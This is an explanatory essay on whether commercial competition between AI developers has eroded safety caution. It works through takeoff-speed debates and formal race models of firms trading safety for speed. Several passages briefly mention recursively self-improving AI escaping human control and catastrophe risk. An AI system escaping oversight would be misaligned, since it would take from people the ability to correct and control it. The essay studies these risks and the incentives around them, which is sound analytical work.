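# Has commercial competition made AI developers less cautious? A prediction about gradual AI progress, checked against 2023 to 2026

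## The prediction: gradual progress, early revenue and less caution

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from being a useful technology to one that transforms the world. They have argued for years about how long that period will last, because its length seems to affect how many organisations will build the most capable systems, how much money those systems will earn, and how much warning everyone else will get. One prediction that came out of this debate was that if AI improved step by step and each step made money, more companies would enter the field, compete harder and take less care over safety. Since 2023, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sold increasingly capable models to a mass market, which makes it possible to compare the prediction with what they did.

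### Gradual and fast takeoff

In a gradual takeoff (also called a slow, soft or continuous takeoff), AI advances over years through a series of increasingly useful systems, without a sudden jump. In a fast takeoff, AI has only a modest effect until some project crosses a threshold. Within months, days or less, that project has a system far beyond human ability. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) begins its history of the debate in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Hanson expected AI to develop somewhat like the technology of the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and then railways over decades.

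The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later defined the gradual view numerically. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so even a slow takeoff would feel abrupt to people living through it.

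Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned the definition into a ratio in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). The ratio is the time one doubling of world output takes divided by the time the next one takes. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four before them, going back to 1100, had ratios between 2 and 3. Davidson's best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, then ratios slightly under 2.

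Christiano expects the slow path because before anyone builds a very powerful system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal. Yudkowsky rejects the claim that the earlier system will be so valuable. He argues that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the effect, just as chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but haven't built spacecraft. In their joint commentary (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky's central scenario is that the economy grows at an unremarkable 5% a year until everyone dies within about three seconds.

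The two pictures differ sharply on how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. Davidson reserves that word for a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. On Christiano's picture, there should be a lot of this pre-transformative revenue, since weaker systems are already valuable. On Yudkowsky's, there may be some, but it never has to become large. Davidson also separates the speed at which capabilities improve from the speed at which they affect the world. Regulation or a lack of physical equipment could keep steadily improving systems out of the economy for years, in which case progress would be gradual but would not bring the early revenue.

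### Why speed would affect competition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Katja Grace summarises the answer in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a weekly reading group on the book. Leading technology projects have tended to be a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest followers. A lead of that size matters little if takeoff lasts decades, but if takeoff lasts weeks, the leader may finish before the second project has properly begun. Slower takeoff therefore keeps rivals closer together.

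In a dissent for the same instalment, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group that invents something useful will normally sell or lease it to the rest of society, where it can be used on a larger scale. To outcompete the whole world by keeping its invention to itself, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. The argument was about power and did not address safety, but it already included the commercial half of the later prediction, that developers sell what they have and the technology spreads.

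Davidson also connects takeoff speed to the number of relevant actors. All else equal, a faster takeoff leads to fewer of them because AI progress has less time to spread around the world, which implies that a slower takeoff leads to more. This alone does not show that any of them will be careless, because the number of companies does not determine how fiercely they compete.

For the step from rivalry to carelessness, Bostrom had a separate argument. As *Superintelligence 28* (2015), a later instalment from the reading group, reports it, several projects may be close to building advanced AI while the first to succeed stands to gain most of the benefit. Each then has a reason to sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. The notes add a qualification that people often miss. Precautions cannot be a pure cost, or nobody would take any even without rivals; whoever wins has to live in the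 world that results. So the argument supports less safety than everyone would like, which need not mean the bare minimum. (Formal race models work out how much less.)

OpenAI's *Charter* (2018), a public statement of its principles, expresses the same worry that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The company promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. (OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

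Bostrom and OpenAI were both thinking about the final stretch before AGI. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster because a rival may otherwise gain customers, investment, staff or a technical lead. In a gradual takeoff, this pressure begins years earlier and applies to ordinary product launches. Far less is at stake in any one launch than in a final race to AGI, but the pressure has much longer to affect a company's habits, its hiring and its investors' expectations.

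### The exchange of August 2021

The clearest early statement of the prediction, and of the best objections to it, is a short discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. JP Addison opened it on 25 August 2021 with the question *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (Addison, 2021). Like many in that community, Addison had long assumed a fast takeoff with a single dominant developer, but was now "at least half-persuaded" of a slow one with many. Addison thought technical safety might well be easier in that world, since people would get more than one try. But Addison expected it to become harder to get the leading laboratories to care about safety, as they became "increasingly economically incentivized to ignore it". Governments might also fall under the influence of increasingly powerful private interests.

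A commenter named Mauricio accepted part of this. If AI looks useful earlier in its development, more actors have a reason to join an intense competition, which raises the risk of a race to the bottom. But Mauricio did not see why companies would have an incentive to *ignore* safety. They might want customers and regulators to ignore it. At worst, companies would then face minimal outside pressure to be careful, as they would in a sufficiently fast takeoff, so the slow case would be no harder. Companies might also hide safety problems from their own employees, or avoid hiring people who worried about them. But they want talented staff, some of whom care about safety, and they want those staff to understand the systems they work on. They also want products that are safe to use, and attempts to bury a problem can draw attention to it. Finally, a slow takeoff makes small and medium-sized accidents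 more likely to happen while there is still time for them to frighten people, change regulations and change what customers buy. A company that expects this has a selfish reason to pay some attention to safety in advance.

Two days later, Addison replied with a hypothetical case in which a safe system costs 10% more to design than an unsafe one. Addison thought a handful of laboratories that nobody had yet "ruthlessly optimized" could probably be persuaded to pay the extra, but a trillion-dollar company would need a great deal of public pressure, because its bosses "didn't get there without being very protective of 10% of their budgets". Addison also conceded that safety might itself create market value, and was unsure what to think about that.

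Mauricio then pointed out that the argument didn't explain why a small laboratory would be more willing than a large one to give up profit. He offered two possible explanations. Shareholders who see how much an AI company is worth may pay closer attention and appoint executives who maximise profit. Or the most ruthless companies may outcompete the others. He also gave three considerations on the other side. Shareholders made rich by AI may care less about each extra dollar. Shareholders and executives may see clearer evidence of danger. And a long takeoff may give one developer the time and economies of scale to build a commanding lead, which would weaken competition. Addison replied that this all seemed reasonable, and the exchange ended there.

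Mauricio's first way of filling the gap does not require competition, because a monopolist with demanding shareholders would also resist the 10%. If the large AI companies of the 2020s turn out to be less careful than the small laboratories they grew from, the cause could be competition, or just their size and need to make a profit.

The 10% was also an illustration and not an estimate, and whether companies will cut corners depends a lot on the real figure. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, made this point in the same discussion using the idea of an alignment tax: the extra time, money and computing power needed to make a system do a task safely. Every developer might accept a tax of 1% of training time, but the prospects are much worse if safety takes a hundred times the computing power plus three years of tests before release.

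### The opposite forecast

Many people who believed in gradual takeoff drew the opposite conclusion. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate. The argument is that weaker systems would fail visibly before stronger ones exist, and these failures would convince governments and developers that the danger is real. Governance would then improve, and the pressure to rush would ease. Davidson lists such warning shots among the reasons to care about takeoff speed, along with the chance to do safety research on systems that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous.

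OpenAI made this view its public strategy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that releasing successively more powerful systems would give people and institutions time to understand them, adapt and regulate. It said a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and expected that developers would need to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures. It also said it was becoming "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models" as those models approached AGI, which almost directly contradicts Addison's forecast. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a theory that made selling products the responsible course. But it conceded that releases might end up "accelerating an unsafe race", and said it would change its plans significantly if the balance of risks and benefits shifted. It also pointed to a cap on its shareholders' returns, meant to weaken the incentive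 that worried Addison.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* holds that slower takeoff helps institutions most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. Yudkowsky doubted that institutions would respond well even with warning. He gave the example of Covid, when the world was alarmed but regulators still moved slowly and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories. He also raised the problem that if one developer sees the warning signs and backs off, a rival will go ahead.

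*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* judges slow takeoff safer on the whole, but raises the worry that it could make people less cautious. If each new system arrives without disaster, people come to see safety concerns as alarmist, and researchers may take each small step without carefully evaluating the risks every time. Caution could decline in this way even if only one company were developing AI.

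Both forecasts can be partly right, because early usefulness may attract rivals and also produce warnings. The forecasts would then differ on which effect is larger and which comes first.

### Four links

The prediction was never a dated, scorable forecast. Addison was asking a question, and neither Addison nor Mauricio named a year, a probability or a way of measuring care. Christiano's definition does have a threshold, but it concerns world output, and nobody can apply it in full until output has doubled within a single year or the four-year doubling has come first. Anyone checking the prediction now has to reconstruct it, with the usual danger that hindsight will choose the measure that gives the wanted answer. It helps to break the claim into parts that can fail separately:

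1. AI progress was gradual, and AI earned large sums before it became transformative.
2. Competition among developers intensified.
3. Developers became less cautious.
4. Competition caused the loss of caution.

A long period of commercially unimportant systems followed by a leap from one laboratory would count against the first link, as would steady technical progress that few customers paid for. "Large" has to mean large enough to change what investors and companies do. Davidson's example of a significant economic impact, about $5 trillion a year added to world output, is far more than it takes for a business to attract rivals.

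The second link would fail if one developer pulled steadily away from the rest, as Mauricio thought economies of scale might allow, or if newcomers stayed out and the leaders felt free to set prices and release dates without considering what the others were doing. The number of companies shows little by itself, because a dozen firms far behind the leader put less pressure on it than one firm a month behind.

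Caution means giving things up for safety. A developer does this by spending time on testing, assigning staff and computing power to safety, delaying or withholding releases, and making promises that bind it. Evidence against the third link would be longer tests, a growing share of resources for safety, more releases held back, and promises that companies kept when keeping them was expensive. The choice of measure matters a great deal, because a company can run ten times as many tests as it did three years earlier and still be less careful if its models have become much more dangerous. OpenAI itself used a relative standard in 2023. It wanted the *ratio* of safety progress to capability progress to rise.

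The fourth link is the hardest to check, because profit-seeking, habituation and an honest belief that the risks are smaller than people feared would all produce the same decline in caution. The link would look doubtful if caution fell before rivals came close, or fell just as far at developers with a comfortable lead. It would look stronger if companies shortened tests or loosened promises soon after a rival's release and gave the rival as their reason. Even if the third link fails and developers have become more careful since 2023, they might still be less careful than they would have been without rivals. Comparing 2023 with 2026 cannot reveal that effect.

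## Why competition would be expected to erode caution

On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

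The people who signed rarely agree about AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers, AI ethicists, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and has long warned of AI catastrophe, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The list passed 1,000 names within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

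A long list of signatures is evidence that many people hold a view, but only weak evidence that the view is right. Most of these signatories are academics, writers and campaigners who do not see Anthropic's internal decisions, and at least one, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded a rival developer, xAI. The organisers' charges are more useful because readers can check them. According to Constantin, the organisers say Anthropic told investors that recursive self-improvement was a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and that they single it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company. They do not claim that it is less careful than other developers.

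They put its conduct down to ambition. The theory of races offers a less personal explanation: even a developer that sincerely fears a disaster cuts back on safety, because by holding back alone it would lose the lead and hardly reduce the danger. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reasoned in much the same way. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models alone while competitors pressed ahead. Economists and philosophers have built several models to work out when this reasoning is correct.

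### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that appeared as a journal article in 2016, sets out the simplest model of how competition could erode caution. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

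A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The number µ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and cutting corners can easily decide the race.

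Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that slightly reduces its safety level s raises its chance of winning by the size of the reduction divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the reduction only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams take full precautions if this value is 1 or more. With µ = 1 and maximal enmity, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Halving the enmity is enough to make two teams perfectly safe, but five teams still run a 60% risk.

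More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with maximal enmity and µ = 2. If nobody knows any capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk at all. If each team knows its own, the risk is 33%, and if everyone knows everyone's, it is 42%. In this last case, the leader's safety depends only on how far ahead it is of the second team. With a long lead it can afford every precaution, and with a rival right behind it can afford almost none. (When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is never worse than either.)

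However, adding teams reduces the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field.

The model fits the worry about gradual takeoff quite well, even though it has a single finish line and nobody sells anything before reaching it. A slow takeoff keeps rivals close together, as Bostrom argued, and companies that sell their AI systems let everyone else measure how capable those systems are. A commercial market is therefore closer to the model's public-information case, where the size of the lead determines how cautious the leader can be without being overtaken.

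### Racing for something with negative value

In Armstrong's model, a team that wins with a safe AI is glad to have won. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a technology so dangerous that, on balance, the firms would be better off if nobody built it. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the probability of catastrophe but slows the firm down. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed, so the technology arrives earlier and is more likely to be catastrophic.

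Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

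Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise wins the builder a prize of 40. A firm with no rivals would expect 28 − 30 = −2 from building it, so it would not build it. But if a rival is certain to build it, the firm expects −30 if it stays out. If it joins, with an even chance of being first and no change in the overall danger, it expects −30 + 14 = −16. It therefore joins, even though it would be better off if no one built AGI.

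An AI company's executives could then sincerely call for AI regulation while spending billions on AI, because a rule that binds everyone removes the reason to race. This reading of the companies is more charitable than the one in the November statement, and it predicts much of the same behaviour.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. It identifies a "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The result applies to races where a catastrophe would harm everyone, the winner takes nearly everything, and later arrivals get little. The last condition is a strong assumption for a gradual takeoff, where developers in second and third place may have plenty of paying customers.

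Resources per firm also matter. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they can also make it safer, since each firm can spend some of them on precautions. A firm may also gain by committing to go slowly. If rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down too, which leaves everyone better off. Kaplan's remark implies that rivals would not have slowed down. Whether that is right depends on the details of the prize.

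### When the profits come along the way

The prediction was about money that developers earn *before* AI becomes transformative, which a model with one prize at the end cannot represent directly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer because its two firms earn profits continuously, and those profits depend on how capable each firm's AI currently is.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below this level. Above it, a disaster can occur, at a rate per unit of time called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that start at this level can avoid the danger if both pace, meaning that they advance at speed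 g. A firm that paces is still exposed if its rival races.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at the rate β. If α = 1, one more unit multiplies a firm's profit by about 2.7, provided the rival's capability doesn't change. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

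Suppose the firms start level, right at the safety boundary, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If they pace together, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and nothing threatens them. With a discount rate of r, this is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If they race together, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β. But the chance of losing everything works like an addition to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Comparing the two, joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

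λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms give up by pacing. Pacing leaves them better off only if the danger they avoid is at least as large.

Now suppose safety advances at g = 0.6, with β = 0.5 and r = 1.2. The table compares a market where α = 1 with one where α = 1.5 because customers pay more for each improvement. In both markets, the hazard is 0.3, which means about a 26% chance of disaster in one unit of time.

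| | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest hazard at which joint pacing pays | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value of joint pacing | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| Value of joint racing at a hazard of 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Better for both firms | Pacing | Racing |

The technology is equally dangerous in both columns. The only change is that capability becomes more lucrative, and that is enough to move both firms from preferring restraint to preferring to race. This is probably the clearest formal version of Addison's fear about laboratories' economic incentives.

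The incentive to rush depends on how steeply profit rises with capability, not on how large profits are. Doubling every profit in the example would double the value of both pacing and racing, so it would not change which is worth more. A company could earn enormous sums from AI and have no added reason to rush if a slightly better model would not earn it much more.

So far this only compares two joint plans, and a plan can be better for both firms without either being able to bring it about. Whether a firm would stick to its part depends on what its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh therefore derive separate cut-offs for equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing. They consider mainly strategies that respond to the current state of the race and not to its whole history:

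- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower cut-off is the same number as in the payoff comparison, but it needs a separate argument. A firm that races forever from the boundary will always be at the frontier, whatever the other firm does, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. Neither firm will therefore accept a plan worth less to it than a joint race. The upper cut-off depends on α alone. In the first column of the table, the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, which falls between them, both firms would be better off pacing, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race.

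In another of their examples, a leader with a small advantage considers keeping to the safe speed until its rival catches up and racing after that. If the rival races throughout, this plan is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing straight away. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. Even in the cooperative equilibrium, a leader that slows down lets the follower catch up.

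A truce is also harder to reach once capability exceeds safety, because the firms must then wait for safety to catch up while still exposed to the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that, in the first column of the table, two evenly matched firms will wait only if their capability exceeds safety by less than about 0.12 units. Beyond that, both prefer to keep racing. If the model is roughly right, developers that delay restraint until the danger is obvious may no longer have an incentive to adopt it.

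Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because developers usually have more capable models internally than they have released, and a firm could speed up for some time before its rival noticed. In the same example, pacing can last only if this lag is shorter than about 0.73 units of time, roughly how long a racing firm needs to double its profit against a rival that stands still. An outside evaluator who reported on internal models would shorten the lag and make restraint easier to sustain.

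Information is dangerous in Armstrong's model because teams make only one decision, and learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep making decisions, so seeing each other's progress lets them catch a rival that breaks the truce.

### How much faster a race would go

These models explain why firms might race, but not how much time the rest of the world would lose as a result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate this for the final stretch before superhuman AI, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and services for customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys them all. If there is none, each keeps a business of some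 value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning this prize against a rival by about 2.5.

When the laboratories race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their combined payoff would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Progress would continue because the supply of computing power doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory has many more chips when it reaches the difficult stages. If the rule could delay the laboratories by no more than a year, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

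Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving the reward a month later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again make up for the later reward. Another 0.5 arise because each laboratory bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates and ignores the rest. The remaining 7.5 arise because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize.

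It would be natural to conclude that the contest causes nearly all of the danger, but that depends on how one does the accounting. Gan removes each force in turn:

| | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both forces present | 50% | 75% |
| Shared hazard only (no contest) | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only (each laboratory counts all the danger it adds) | 3.1% | 33% |
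| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement. Removing the shared hazard first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards achieves only the last 39% of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private benefit of speed, including its chance at the prize. Either force alone would produce a much slower race.

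The distinction matters for the prediction because only the contest is commercial competition in the ordinary sense. The shared hazard would exist even among laboratories that did not care who came first, because each laboratory, like a polluting factory, would bear only a small part of any damage it caused.

Adding laboratories speeds up the race in Gan's main calculation. Two laboratories would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk, while four would put in the maximum of 95% and run an 81% risk. In a variant where each additional laboratory also adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

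Restraint by a single developer helps a little. If one of the three slows to the level of the common rule, the others go from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic that rivals will follow. In Gan's model, rivals match a slight slowdown with one of their own only if the prize is large relative to the business that every survivor keeps. If the prize is relatively small, they speed up.

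More safety research does not remove the problem either. Raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduces the racing risk from 75% to about 54%. But the laboratories use some of the added safety to race harder, and capability research rises from 50% to 75%. This is why Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that lets each company choose its own speed. Safety budgets are also an unreliable measure of caution, because a developer can devote five times as much computing power to safety and still move faster.

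Gan's most unexpected remedy is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. Each laboratory's research would then advance a shared frontier, and none could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories would withhold some findings or publish them late, and foreign rivals would also read what they published.

### What the models assume

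The models show that reasonable people who dislike the risk can, in principle, end up taking it because of one another. They do not show that this happened at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For example, the 18 months in Gan's headline comparison are an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and so is the 75% risk. Gan then assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce exactly that result. Only the 69 months are an output of the model, and Gan attributes to the contest whatever speed impatience and the shared hazard do not explain.

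If the full-speed risk is 25%, the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. The contest then accounts for 44% of the improvement on average, with 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. No strength of contest fits the assumed speed if the risk is below about 12% or the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. Gan notes that median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though the risk from a takeoff at full speed should presumably be higher than the risk from AI in general.

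Beliefs about risk also make the mechanism harder to recognise from outside. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race when the hazard is low because racing is better for both, but they may also race when the hazard is moderate because neither trusts the other. Someone who sees only their speed cannot tell whether they are racing out of mistrust or because they judge the danger to be small.

The models are weakest in how they treat revenue, which the prediction was about. Gan's laboratories devote 45% of their computing power to customers when they race, but the income from those customers does not enter their payoff. Including it could change the result in either direction. A laboratory might hesitate to move chips into research if they were earning money from customers, which would slow the race. But if customers go to whoever has the best model, their money is another reason to do research.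 Fudenberg and Koh do include profits, but their firms cannot choose how much to spend on safety, which advances at its own fixed speed. Firms in their model can be cautious only by going slower, so it doesn't cover cuts to testing, safety staff or other precautions. Customers also never pay extra for a safer product.

Some of the models' assumptions may make restraint look harder than it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms with any concern for the wider damage would find it easier to pace themselves. Even without that concern, unconditional racing is irrational if the hazard is high enough. In Armstrong's model, teams take full precautions when skill matters enough and they don't know how close the race is.

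Fudenberg and Koh's result also doesn't clearly show that competition is to blame for racing. When β is zero in their payoff comparison, rivals can't affect a firm's profits, and the firm should pace only when the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, which is 0.4 in the first column of the earlier table. At a hazard of 0.3, this firm would race, while two competitors would both prefer to pace if they could trust each other. The steep rise of profit with capability is enough to make a monopolist hurry. Competition could still be responsible if it makes profit rise so steeply, since a company with rivals can win their customers by improving its model, which a monopolist can't do.

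## Why some doubt that competition has eroded caution

A company may be able to win customers from its rivals with a safer AI system as well as with a more capable one. Fudenberg and Koh's model excludes this possibility by assuming that customers pay only for capability. Some people who doubt the prediction think that real customers do pay for safety, and that competition has therefore kept developers careful or even made them more careful. Others accept that developers have become less careful in some respects but blame inexperience, politics or enthusiasm, which could also have affected a company without rivals.

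### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes competition will make AI developers more cautious, and calls this a race to the top. In September 2023 it published its first safety framework, a written policy stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It hoped other companies would feel pressure to match it. Anthropic (2026) describes the intended result as an industry whose members have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. Voluntary policies would then become industry standards and perhaps laws.

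The plan requires Anthropic to be a serious competitor. As the commentator Philipp Dubach reconstructs the reasoning in *Two Anthropics*, a laboratory that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, or laboratories that care less will set the norms there. A strong position also helps it hire good safety researchers and gives it credibility with governments.

Some of this happened. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters against bioweapon-related requests much like Anthropic's. California, New York and the EU have started to require the leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic also says its policy led it to build better safeguards.

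Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave more examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. It also funded research into what happens inside AI models for about four years and published all of it, although the work had no commercial value. These examples show that a company can put caution ahead of commercial gain and still become one of the leaders. They are weaker evidence that competition produces caution, since by Amodei's account the company was resisting commercial pressure in both cases.

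Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes the best reply in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025). Adler accepts that competition gets some problems fixed. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one developer solves the problem, its rivals have to solve it quickly too. But pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. Meta did not publish a safety framework until 17 months after Anthropic. How long the last company takes to adopt good practices matters a great deal, because a single careless developer with a capable enough model could cause a catastrophe. Adler therefore wants minimum standards for all developers, in addition to competition.

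The fact that other companies adopted similar policies doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause. Dubach points out that companies under the same regulatory pressure might have written such policies anyway. Anthropic's own assessment of the plan is mixed. It had hoped that when its models reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but this mostly did not happen.

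### Customers, courts and staff

Much of the evidence that customers reward safety is about business customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that the software company Salesforce built a closer relationship with Anthropic because its own customers, especially in finance and health care, considered Claude more secure than other models. Amodei argues that selling to businesses also gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, because a company that relies on advertising has a reason to make its products addictive. If so, the effect of competition depends partly on which customers developers compete for.

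A survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third in 2025, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes these figures. The revenue figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own investors showed a smaller gap. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion from selling direct access to its models, mostly for other businesses to build on, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion.

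Both measures count money that customers spent on Claude for any reason, so neither shows how much they spent because of safety. Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to performance, especially at programming. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it for its handling of spreadsheets and slides. A more informative measure would be how much extra customers pay for the safer of two models that perform equally well.

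Even when customers ask for safety, they may mean something narrow. Kate Jensen, formerly Anthropic's head of sales, said they want to know whether the model makes things up, follows instructions and does what they asked. A bank that sends a model 10,000 requests a day will notice a fault that occurs once in a thousand requests. It will probably never notice that the same model has a small chance of helping someone make a weapon, and it would bear very little of the resulting harm. Competition for such customers could even shift money from preventing rare dangers to fixing visible faults. On a Lawfare podcast, Adler described much of what companies do as "brand safety", meaning protecting their reputation and avoiding offence.

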